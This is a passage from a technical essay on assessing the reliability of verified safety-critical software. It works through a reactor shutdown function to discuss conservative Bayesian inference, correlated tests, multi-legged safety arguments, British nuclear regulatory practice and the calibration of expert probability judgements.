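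For a verified program, the greater danger is that testers may check its output against the same specification used in the proof. If the proof is sound, the program will then pass every test, even if the specification has the wrong pressure limit. The tests therefore cannot reduce the doubt of 0.01 about the specification. In the worst case, a function with a wrong specification fails on every real demand, so the expected pfd stays at about 0.01 however many tests the program passes.

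The testers should instead check whether the simulated reactor stays within safe limits derived from the plant's requirements without consulting the specification. Even then, if the simulator were built from the proof's environment model, the tests would not reduce the doubt of 5 × 10⁻³ about that model.

The important quantity is the probability that the function is bad and the tests cannot reveal it. If the tests had a 1% chance of being useless for reasons unrelated to the function's faults, such as a broken logging program, this would add at most 0.015 × 0.01, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, to the expected pfd. This bound alone exceeds the regulator's limit. Engineers can reduce this doubt by planting known faults in copies of the program and confirming that the tests detect them.

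### When tests pass or fail together

The formulas also assume that each test is an independent draw. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons to doubt this. A failure can corrupt a program's memory and cause more failures, and inputs that change gradually can stay for a while in the region where the program fails. The tests may also all happen to be easy. Independence is more plausible for a shutdown function in service, where demands are a year apart and the system resets between them, than for thousands of simulated demands run one after another.

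Salako and Zhao represent the doubt with a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the pfd *p* and the probability *λ* that a failure follows a failure. If *λ* equals *p*, the tests are independent. If *λ* is larger, results tend to cluster. If *λ* = 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are, because the testers have in effect run only one.

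In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to become confident that it is at most 10⁻⁴. Here the quantity of interest is the confidence in a limit rather than the expected pfd. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests cluster. The worst-case confidence is then:

| Clean tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% chance that tests cluster |
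|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.3% |

Beyond about 55,000 failure-free tests, further successes lower confidence in the system. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A bad system whose tests all give the same result would almost certainly pass them, so such a long run without failure is evidence that the tests are uninformative.

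A possibly perfect system does not have this problem, because a perfect system also passes every test. The confidence never falls, but it may stop rising. If *θ* is the prior probability of perfection and *φ* is the probability that the tests cluster, the worst-case confidence in a limit *b* approaches

*θ* / [*θ* + (1 − *b*)*φ*].

For the shutdown function, with *θ* = 0.985, this is 99.9% if *φ* is 0.001 and 99.5% if *φ* is 0.005. If *φ* is 0.015 or more, the confidence stays at 98.5% throughout testing. In the worst case, testing therefore adds no confidence if the doubt about independence is at least as large as the doubt about perfection.

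A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim if the assessor rules out the possibility that the system is perfect. Salako and Zhao consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can claim a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If there is a 0.35% probability that the test outcomes cluster, the pfd that can be claimed with the same confidence is 0.1, over 2,000 times worse. The possibility that a failure makes the next one less likely has practically no effect on the claim when no test has failed.

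An assessor can be more confident in the long run after a few early failures than after none, because the failures prove that the tests can fail and so rule out the possibility that all the results are the same. This helps little when a function's safety case relies on perfection, but planted faults can provide some of the same reassurance without a failure in the real program.

Confidence also falls when the artificial two-point prior is replaced with a complete, smooth one. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider three assessors whose priors are Beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1 and are often used by engineers for this purpose. All three expect a pfd of 10⁻⁴ on average, but their confidence that it is no worse than that ranges from 60% to 83%. Each also allows a 5%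 chance that the tests cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence at first stays close to the usual Bayesian answer, then peaks and falls towards zero. It stays close longest for the most confident assessor. Salako and Zhao prove that the fall eventually happens for any continuous prior that allows for clustering.

### Adding more beliefs and allowing for failures

An assessor can often defend more than one belief. For example, suppose a few realistic trials and a review of the design justify 99.9% confidence that the shutdown function's pfd is no worse than 0.01. Combined with 98.5% confidence in 10⁻⁴, this reduces the largest possible expected pfd before any formal testing from 0.0151 to

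(0.985 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.014 × 0.01) + (0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.0012.

One modest extra belief is therefore worth a factor of twelve.

For years researchers had to solve each such combination of beliefs and test results separately. Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve a large class of them at once in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into any number of ranges and gives a probability for each. From these probabilities and the test results, which may include failures, the method calculates the smallest possible chance that the system will survive a given number of future demands.

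In the worst case, each range's probability again sits at a single point. After failure-free tests, the location of that point depends on one critical pfd. Ranges below the critical pfd have their probability at their upper end, ranges above it at their lower end, and the range that contains it at the critical value. This reduces a search over infinitely many priors to solving an equation for one number. If some tests failed, the lowest ranges instead have their probability at their lower ends, because failures count most heavily against the smallest pfds. As the assessor adds more and narrower ranges, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer, so the assessor can add beliefs one at a time and see how much each changes the result.

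Salako and Muhammad compare the method with a uniform prior, the Beta distribution that treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges and discard the rest of its shape. The table gives the number of demands a system must handle, including any failures, to have a 99% chance of surviving 46 more:

| Failures in the tests | Uniform prior | Worst case for three ranges |
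|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,000 to 63,000 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 76,000 to 86,000 |

The worst-case figures depend on where the ranges begin and end. They are so high partly because a uniform prior very poorly describes what anyone believes about a verified program. That prior gives only one chance in 10,000 to a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. Under Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, an assessor who starts with 98.5% confidence in perfection would need only seven failure-free demands to make the same claim.

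If the assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges, then after a failure the guaranteed chance of surviving any future demand drops to zero. It stays there however many successes follow, because nothing the assessor has said rules out a system that is bound to fail. With three ranges, the guarantee can recover if the third begins at a low enough pfd (below about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in this example).

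### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

The obvious objection is that nobody believes a pfd must be either exactly 10⁻⁴ or exactly 0.0011. Popov, a colleague of several of the method's inventors, points out that an assessor who misses a target cannot tell whether the system is inadequate or the calculation is too conservative. He also complains that the papers do not explain how practitioners should arrive at the few probabilities the method needs. Bishop and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that a real expert who saw a long failure-free record would come to believe the pfd was well below *y*, and that their single-belief result does not allow for this.

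Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated probabilities describe what the assessor believes, while the worst-case prior shows what someone could still believe without contradicting them. They defend a guarantee of zero, which some may find absurd, as showing how little the assessor has committed to. As a practical compromise, Zhao and colleagues let assessors exclude priors that fit their stated beliefs but seem unreasonable to them, provided they do so before seeing the test results. Excluding a prior afterwards because it gives an embarrassing answer would defeat the purpose of making a conservative claim.

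The usual alternative is not obviously more reasonable. One example is a smooth Beta prior with its first parameter set to 1 and its second chosen to give 98.5% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The expected pfd is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ before any tests and 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ after 1,000 failure-free ones, both well within the regulator's limit. But under this prior, the chance that the pfd exceeds 10⁻³ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. An assessor who gives a 1% chance to a wrong specification cannot believe that, because an error such as a pressure limit in the wrong units could make the function miss every demand. This near-certainty comes from the shape of the curve rather than anything the assessor stated, and it is why the tests appear to make almost no difference.

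The pessimistic point in the worst-case prior for the shutdown function is plausible, because a function that fails once in 900 demands could be one whose requirements overlook a type of accident that makes up one demand in 900. Placing the other 98.5% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁴ is unrealistic, because a proof is evidence that the function never fails, not that it fails once in 10,000 demands. An assessor can correct this by assigning some of the probability to the function never failing, as long as they can defend the figure. CBI is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, so its result can be too optimistic if the stated beliefs are wrong. If the doubt is really 0.164 rather than 0.015, the expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands could be as high as 1.67 × 10⁻⁴, well above the supposedly conservative 1.06 × 10⁻⁴.

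## Combining a proof with other evidence for the same claim

The calculations so far used the proof to set a starting belief about the shutdown function, and failure-free tests to update it. Safety cases more often present the proof and the tests as separate arguments for the same claim. Engineers call each argument, with its own evidence, a leg, and the whole a multi-legged argument. They hope that if one leg is flawed, the other will still support the claim. For example, a 1997 British defence standard suggested one leg of logical proof and one of statistical testing.

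A second leg of the argument changes only how confident people can be in the equipment, whereas a second protection channel can shut the reactor down when the first one fails.

### Two kinds of doubt

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-legged arguments*, and again in a revised version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), separated doubt about a leg's evidence from doubt about its assumptions. In their testing leg, a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻³. The other 1% is doubt about the evidence, since a worse system could have been lucky. But the 99% also assumes that the tests resemble real demands and are independent of each other. If the doubt about the evidence is *α* and the doubt about the assumptions is *p*, and the claim is false whenever the assumptions are,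 then

doubt about the claim ≤ *α*(1 − *p*) + *p*.

If *p* and *α* are both 1%, the bound is about 2%. More tests can make *α* arbitrarily small, but the bound never falls below *p*.

A proof leg has only the second kind of doubt, because the claim is true if the leg's assumptions hold and the verification succeeds. For the shutdown function, *p* is again 0.0151.

When an assessor combines a proof with tests, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false and the tests also mislead. So

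doubt ≤ *P*(both legs' assumptions false) + *α* × *P*(only the proof's assumptions false).

Bloomfield and Littlewood set *α* and both assumption doubts at 0.1. The doubt is then 0.19 with testing alone and 0.10 with the proof alone. It falls to 0.019 with both, provided the assumptions fail independently.

They thought it unreasonable to assume independence, because anyone who found that the tests did not resemble real operation would wonder whether the engineers had misunderstood the plant in other ways, including in the specification. They illustrated the effect with two testing legs, again with *α* and *p* at 0.1. If the chance that both sets of assumptions are false is 0.01, the second leg reduces the doubt from 0.19 to 0.109. If that chance is 0.05, the doubt falls to 0.145, and if it is 0.1, the doubt stays at 0.19.

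In principle, engineers could choose assumptions that are less likely to fail together than independent ones would be. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect this to require weaker assumptions, and therefore more evidence in each leg. They also cite the discouraging example of physicists around the world, who checked each other's measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and still overstated their accuracy.

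### What a shared error costs

Suppose two legs each have a 0.05 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05², or 0.0025. Now suppose that 0.02 of each leg's 0.05 comes from the same specification error. If that error is present, both legs are wrong. If it is absent, each leg still has about a 0.03 chance of being wrong for reasons of its own. The chance that both are wrong is therefore

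0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

more than eight times the figure for independent legs. Halving the chance of each leg's own errors would reduce it only to 0.0202, while halving the chance of the shared error would reduce it to about 0.011.

The same thing happens with the shutdown function. Suppose the testing leg is 46,000 clean demands, enough for 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, with a 0.05 doubt about its assumptions. If the proof and the tests are independent, together they reduce the doubt from 0.0151 to 0.0009. If half of the 0.01 doubt about the specification also applies to the tests, perhaps because both teams copied a pressure limit from the same document, the doubt falls only to 0.0056.

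### A model with six variables

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a proof and a test in more detail with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. Theirs has six:

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
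| *Z* | Whether the specification is correct | – |
| *O* | Whether the oracle, which judges if a test passed, is correct | *Z* |
| *S* | The system's true pfd | *Z* |
| *V* | Whether verification succeeds | *Z*, *S* |
| *T* | Whether the tests show no failures | *O*, *S* |
| *C* | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | *V*, *T* |

The claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 10⁻³. If the specification is correct, a perfect system usually passes verification and an imperfect one rarely does. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong test oracle never detects a failure.

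In their most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. However, this result depends on an odd set of beliefs. The oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, but only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. In practice one would expect the opposite, since testers often take their idea of correct behaviour from the specification. The paper gives the covariance between the two as 0.075, but the probabilities it lists make it −0.075. Changing the sign and leaving everything else alone removes most of the benefit:

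| Specification and oracle errors | Proof alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend not to coincide (the published example) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Independent | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| Tend to coincide | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful proof can make an assessor less confident. The effect is easiest to see with the beliefs behind one of their graphs, in the extreme case where the specification and the oracle are always right or wrong together. Imagine 1,000 systems that fit those beliefs and put them through 4,602 tests, then verification:

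| Systems remaining | Specification and oracle right | Both wrong | Pfd above 10⁻³ | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 206 | 20.6% |
| After the tests | 471 | 200 | 59 | 8.8% |
| After the tests and the proof | 367 | 200 | 59 | 10.4% |

The tests remove nearly every bad system that has a working oracle. Verification then removes another 104 systems, but nearly all of these meet the claim. Forty are perfect systems that wrongly fail verification, and the rest have faults that cause failures less than once in a thousand demands. Verification removes none of the 200 systems with a wrong specification, so they make up a larger share of the remaining systems and include all but a few of the dangerous ones.

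This assumes that a wrong specification never prevents a proof. The errors in libcrux's specification suggest otherwise, because they would have made the proofs impossible to finish. If verification exposed half of the wrong specifications in this example, the doubt would fall to 6.3%. The proof helps as long as verification exposes more than about 22% of them.

Passing tests can also lower confidence. In another example, an assessor starts with 99.6% confidence in the claim and expects a pfd of around 4 × 10⁻⁴. The system then passes all 17,921 tests. A system as good as the assessor expected would have failed about seven times, so a broken oracle becomes a plausible explanation for the lack of failures. The chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. A wrong oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse system, so confidence in the claim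 falls to 67%.

In the most striking case, a proof alone raises confidence from 80% to 96.6% and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it from 80% to 99.96%, but the two together raise it only to 96.7%. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs behind this case look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever hold them. They found no case in which adding clean tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence, though in one example 19,921 tests added less than 0.01 percentage points.

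Failure-free tests can lower confidence in a claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is small. Littlewood and Wright prove that such tests can never lower confidence in a claim of perfection, with or without a proof. A claim of perfection also avoids the problem in Salako and Zhao's model of clustered tests. An assessor who claims only a small pfd should therefore estimate how many failures a system that just met the claim would have produced, and check the test oracle carefully if the tests showed none.

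### Sizewell B and British practice

Sizewell B's software system covered all faults, but its hard-wired system covered only the more likely ones, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. The plant therefore relied on software alone for the less likely faults. In October 1991 a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

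Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the resulting safety case as having two legs, one based on the quality of the development process and the other on direct examination of the finished software. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers the part of the second leg in which analysts examined the source code without running it. Ward also cites work by the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, to show that the program in the memory chips was equivalent to that source code. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that MALPAS, the analysis tool used at Sizewell B, will also verify the protection software of two new reactors, in the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool. ONR (2024) noted after an inspection that testing also has a significant role in the safety case for that software.

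ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British reactors. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, keeps the two legs:

- Production excellence means good practice at every stage from the first specification to the commissioned system, including tests of every function.
- Independent confidence-building means that a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods.

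A strong leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound. Under the guide, the legs also depend on each other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to re-examine the whole production process as well as correct them, because the faults cast doubt on it. A purely statistical standard would be less strict. By Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures, one failure in about 6,600 demands still supports a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. But Littlewood and Wright report that the British nuclear industry would not accept a failure in testing, whatever the statistics implied.

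The lowest pfd that ONR accepts for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴, which is also the limit for the shutdown function. Further legs can increase confidence that a system achieves 10⁻⁴, but they do not currently justify a lower claim. Under the guide, a lower figure could become acceptable if software engineering advances. For now, a plant that needs more protection should normally add a simple hardware system, as Sizewell B did to reach a combined target of 10⁻⁷.

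ONR's two legs protect well against careless programming, but both rely on the same specification. The supplier validates the system against it, and the independent team confirms that the tests trace back to it. The main safeguard against an error in the specification is a check, in the second leg, that it is adequate. Experience in aviation suggests that this check deserves a large share of the effort. Specialists consulted for a 2022 review commissioned by ONR said that, since 1992, no certified jet airliner had been lost because its software failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 Max, the software met requirements that were unsafe.

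### Making the legs differ

For the shutdown function, engineers could separate the proof from the tests in these ways:

| What the legs might share | How to separate them |
|---|---|
| Specification | The testers work from an analysis of possible accidents and never see the formal specification |
| Team | A different organisation runs the tests, and the two teams do not settle unclear requirements between themselves |
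| Tools | The tests run the compiled program on the plant's type of computer, with none of the software used in the proof |
| Test criterion | A test passes if the simulated fuel stays undamaged, not if the output matches the specification |
| Model of the plant | The simulator uses measurements from similar reactors instead of the proof's environment model |

Two activities can have different names without being independent. A qualification framework from EDF Energy (2024), which operates the Sizewell B nuclear power station, includes static code analysis both to compensate for weaknesses in how the software was produced and as an independent check. ONR allows this only if the two analyses are suitably different, for example because they use different tools.

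An assessor can find out what the legs still share by listing each leg's assumptions and tracing every one to the document, person or measurement it came from. Two teams that have never met may still have taken the pressure limit from the same table. The assessor then asks, for each assumption, whether the other leg would reveal the mistake if the assumption were false. A pressure limit in the wrong units would soon damage the simulated fuel, so the tests would catch it. An accident that neither team has thought of would not appear in the tests or the proof.

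Engineers could replace part of this judgement with a measurement by planting errors in the specification. They would make 30 copies, each with a different realistic mistake, and write a separate program to satisfy each one. If the tests expose all 30 programs, then with 95% confidence the chance of missing a similar mistake is below about 10%. At most a tenth of the 0.01 doubt about the specification is then common to both legs, and the combined doubt falls from 0.0056 to about 0.0018.

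That experiment covers only mistakes someone could think of planting. If both teams overlook the same requirements, the 1.6% doubt about missing requirements remains however many tests the program passes. To reduce it, the engineers need evidence that does not depend on either team's imagination, such as records of what happened at similar reactors.

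## Whether the probabilities mean anything

The assessment of the shutdown function relies on figures such as the 1.6% doubt about missing requirements. Many practising engineers distrust such figures, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). If asked how reliable a piece of software is, Daniels and Tudor would answer either 1 or 0.

The objection is that the probability assigned to a design fault expresses only how the assessor feels. The fault is either present in the program or absent, and nobody has a population of similar systems in which to count such faults. Experts can offer a figure like 10⁻⁴ instead, but nobody can check it.

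Bayesians reply that a probability measures how strongly the evidence justifies a belief, and that anyone making a decision weighs doubts, with or without numbers. This is a good reply to the objection that a fault is either present or absent, but a poor one to the objection about checking.

### Uncertainty about a fault that already exists

A program's faults are already fixed, but an assessor who doesn't know what they are can still reasonably assign probabilities to them. In the same way, a card lying face down is already the ace of spades or not, yet a player who hasn't seen it can sensibly bet on it at 51 to 1.

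Decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a further review of the specification would cost £1 million and find half of the remaining errors, and that an undetected error would cost £200 million. The review is worth paying for if the probability of an error in the specification is above 1%, so a manager who turns it down is acting as if the probability were lower. That implied probability may still be wrong. Bayes' theorem does not determine the starting probability, so someone can hold consistent beliefs and still start from 10⁻⁹ where 10⁻² would be sensible.

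Daniels and Tudor also criticize the formula for failure-free tests, which assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every run. They imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that wraps round to zero on the 65,536th run and causes a failure. After 65,535 clean runs, the formula would put the pfd below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, but the program would fail on the next run.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that such examples break the conditions for using the formula. A proper test would start each run with the counter at a value it could have in service. If all values were equally likely, the pfd would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Three thousand such tests would probably miss the fault, but they would justify only the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³, which is true. Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumption may hold for a software interlock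 that stores nothing between runs, which is a fair description of a simple shutdown function.

### Choosing what to count

Bertolino and Strigini suggested that an assessor could estimate the frequency of perfection by counting how many of a company's similar programs appeared to be free of defects, or by checking how often similar proofs had missed a defect. They expected that, in most cases, there would be too few programs or proofs to count and their similarity would be too doubtful.

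Calculating any frequency requires judging which cases are similar enough to count together, since even two memory chips are not identical. That judgement matters far more for software. One supercomputer provided data on 25,000 memory modules, but nobody has that many verified shutdown functions to count. For missing requirements, counting by spacecraft gave a 79% chance, about 50 times the 1.6% from counting by function, and the 1.6% relied on a guess at the number of functions.

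In a mailing-list post in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, Jones (2022) complained that without data on what happens in the real world, choosing between statistical techniques is "opinions all the way down". This criticism is fair for missing requirements but too harsh for the fault rate for short specifications, which came from examining 350 such specifications.

### How good experts' figures are

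A single outcome rarely refutes a probability. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of the H5N1 flu pandemic that never came. An expert who had put its chance at 70% would have been more surprised than one who had said 10%, but both forecasts would have been defensible. Forecasters can be judged only over many forecasts, and only if they state their probabilities as numbers.

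The smaller the stated doubt, the more systems are needed to check it. If assessors put the doubt at 1% for each of 300 systems and none of the claims turned out to be false, that would support the figure at 95% confidence. Supporting a doubt of 10⁻⁴ in the same way would take about 30,000 systems. Someone would also have to find out whether each claim was true, and a fault that appears once in a thousand years may never be found.

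Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true probability of failure on demand of a good one.

Physicists get more feedback than that, but they are still overconfident. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff compared published error margins with other measurements of the same quantities. A 98% range should miss 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% missed. In seven other sets of measurements, between 7% and 57% missed, with a median of 14%. People do worse still when psychologists ask them for 98% ranges for facts that can be looked up. Typically 20–45% of the true values fall outside the ranges, for both subject experts and lay people.

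Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations about six times in ten million. In some fields they did so 12% of the time. In nuclear physics, 5% of the differences were so large that under a bell curve they would occur only about 6 times in 100,000.

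That last comparison is alarming for anyone who writes down 10⁻⁴, although it is not entirely fair to the physicists. They reported standard deviations, and readers assume the bell curve. But the causes of large errors are familiar from verification. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, near Geneva, nobody there considered how local trains affected measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the collider's beam pipe and disturbed its magnets.

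There is no comparable record for people who assess safety-critical software, and little reason to expect them to do better than physicists. If a stated doubt of about 2% were really 14%, as in the median case from 1986, the bound on the shutdown system's pfd would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ even with a conventional second channel, and would exceed the regulator's limit.

### What development standards show

Many assessors rely on the standard the developers followed instead of judging the software directly. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels and recommends stricter methods for higher levels. The highest level corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for concluding that software developed with the methods for a given level has the corresponding pfd. The aviation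 software standard, DO-178C, states that meeting one of its levels does not imply any failure rate.

Direct evidence is scarce and disputed. In about 1996, Lloyd's Register and another company analysed software for the Lockheed C-130J military transport aircraft. Andy German later reported no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between software at Level A, the strictest level of the aviation standard, and Level B. The programming language seemed to matter much more. Code in SPARK, a language designed for verification, had a tenth of the error rate of Ada code, which had a tenth of the rate of C code.

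Daniels, in *Thorough Test Suite?*, recalls being one of the team leaders at Lloyd's Register. In another post in the same discussion, Daniels (2019) called the analysis flawed because time pressure had forced the team to examine the code before anyone had tested it. If so, the results are weak evidence about software that has been through the whole process. Levels A and B are also very similar, with 71 and 69 objectives in the current version of the standard, so a study would need a lot of data to detect a difference.

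Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on the service record, arguing that nearly 30 years of flying have shown the aviation standard to be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that this is itself a statistical argument, but presented without statistics. To complete it, someone would have to show that most systems achieved the target of 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because they followed the standard. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft's software will meet the target too.

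Suppose 60 types of aircraft had flown their whole service lives without a catastrophe caused by software. If the next type resembled them, the chance of such a catastrophe during its service life would be below about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is a useful starting figure for a calculation that uses the probability of perfection, but it is far from proof that the software is safe.

### A proposed experiment

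*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed a way to obtain such figures. Their theory is that certification works because following the standard makes people confident that the software has no dangerous faults, and that this confidence, together with flights without failures, justifies letting the aircraft fly. They wanted to find out whether the numbers support this theory and whether certifiers find it plausible.

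To get the numbers, the researchers would ask certifiers questions about frequencies. For example, out of 100 systems that have met all seven objectives in one section of the standard, how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements? The researchers would also count how many such systems had been in use without failing in that way. They would then combine the answers into a probability of perfection for software that meets the whole standard.

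They would then model how confidence grows with the fleet. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, but only about a thousand test flights before certification. That is too few to justify a prediction for the type's whole life, but it may be enough for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet. For example, with a 90% probability of perfection and no failures so far, the worst-case chance of completing ten times as many further flights without a failure is about 93%.

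Nobody seems to have run the experiment by 2022. In their letter that year, Littlewood and Strigini still wrote that a rough estimate of this kind "would fit well" into their reasoning, and cited no results.

Even a successful experiment would not show that certifiers' probabilities are right. If certifiers found the theory plausible, that would show only that it describes how they think. They could be as overconfident as physicists have been about their error margins, and a count of trouble-free systems would miss faults that have yet to cause a failure. A stronger test would be to record certifiers' probabilities now and compare them with what happens over the following decades.

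### Published methods that gave implausible answers

Even good input figures are of little use if the method that combines them is faulty. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance case. They reproduced each technique's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer remained sensible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques and had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

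One technique starts with an assessor's opinion of each piece of evidence and calculates how well the evidence as a whole supports the claim that a system is safe. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for safety |
|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.80 |
| Evidence for one hazard turns out to be very poor | 0.77 |
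| The same poor evidence, with 19 other hazards counted as one | 0.08 |

Unfavourable evidence about one hazard barely changes the result, because favourable evidence about the others outweighs it. Relabelling the other hazards then changes the result greatly, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

In a second technique, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. A third technique gave identical results for two systems whose risks differed by a factor of about a million, because it considered the frequency of failures separately from their severity.

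Hardly any of the techniques came with evidence that they work. One team ran an experiment with 31 students, but apparently used the same data to tune the method and to test it. Another asked 21 safety experts about its method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

Graydon and Holloway do not blame probability theory. They want proponents to show that different analysts get similar results from the same argument, that different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and that systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Consistency alone would not be enough, since a technique that rated every argument "medium" would be perfectly consistent.

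The sum of doubts used for the shutdown function handles some of their examples well. If confidence in the completeness of the list were 0.1%, the doubt would be at least 0.999 and the bound would guarantee almost nothing. Grouping hazards differently doesn't change the result, as long as the assessor also adds up their doubts. But the estimate for the specification multiplies a fault rate by the number of pieces in the specification, and two sensible engineers could count them differently. With six pieces instead of three, the middle estimate rises from 4.4% to 7.2%. Nobody has compared sums of this kind with accident records.

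### Arguing first and calculating later

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep the numbers but give them a smaller role. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, engineers first look for an argument that is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. They search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For the shutdown function, one defeater is that the pressure limit might be in the wrong units. The engineers must refute each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is negligible. They estimate their confidence in the argument only after they judge it logically sound.

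This gives Bloomfield and Rushby an answer to Graydon and Holloway. An argument with one badly supported hazard would fail the logical check, so an assessor would never average the bad evidence with the good. The answer is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decision to human judgement. The assessor must decide whether each claim is true before giving it a probability, and it is unclear how much doubt a "true" claim may carry.

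They no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method, because the calculated confidence in a large argument is always very low, whatever its structure. They still consider it right for some steps. It suits the shutdown function, whose argument has only four conditions and needs all of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method includes averaging the confidence in claims that each cover a separate part of a problem. If engineers are 95% confident about one part and 50% confident about the other, the average is 72.5%. That could be the probability that a part chosen at random is safe, but the probability that both parts are safe is at most 50%. The average also rises to 90.9% if someone splits the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each. Bloomfield and Rushby call that example contrived, since each smaller claim would normally rest on less evidence and deserve less confidence.

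The search for defeaters is probably the most valuable part of Assurance 2.0, because it might uncover a missing requirement, which calculating probabilities will not do. But engineers can refute only the defeaters they think of. An argument about a verified operating system could have seemed indefeasible in 2013, the year before researchers described Rowhammer. Strict logic may also discourage useful critics. Graydon warns in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that formalising an argument could limit its audience.

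### Giving a range instead of a number

An assessor who cannot justify a single probability can give an interval, or more generally a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such a set and reports the most pessimistic probability in it.

Several of the techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. If an assessor assigns 0.90 to a claim being true and 0.01 to its being false, and leaves 0.09 undecided, the belief in the claim is 0.90 and its plausibility is 0.99. A single probability of 0.95 would not distinguish evidence against the claim from a lack of evidence.

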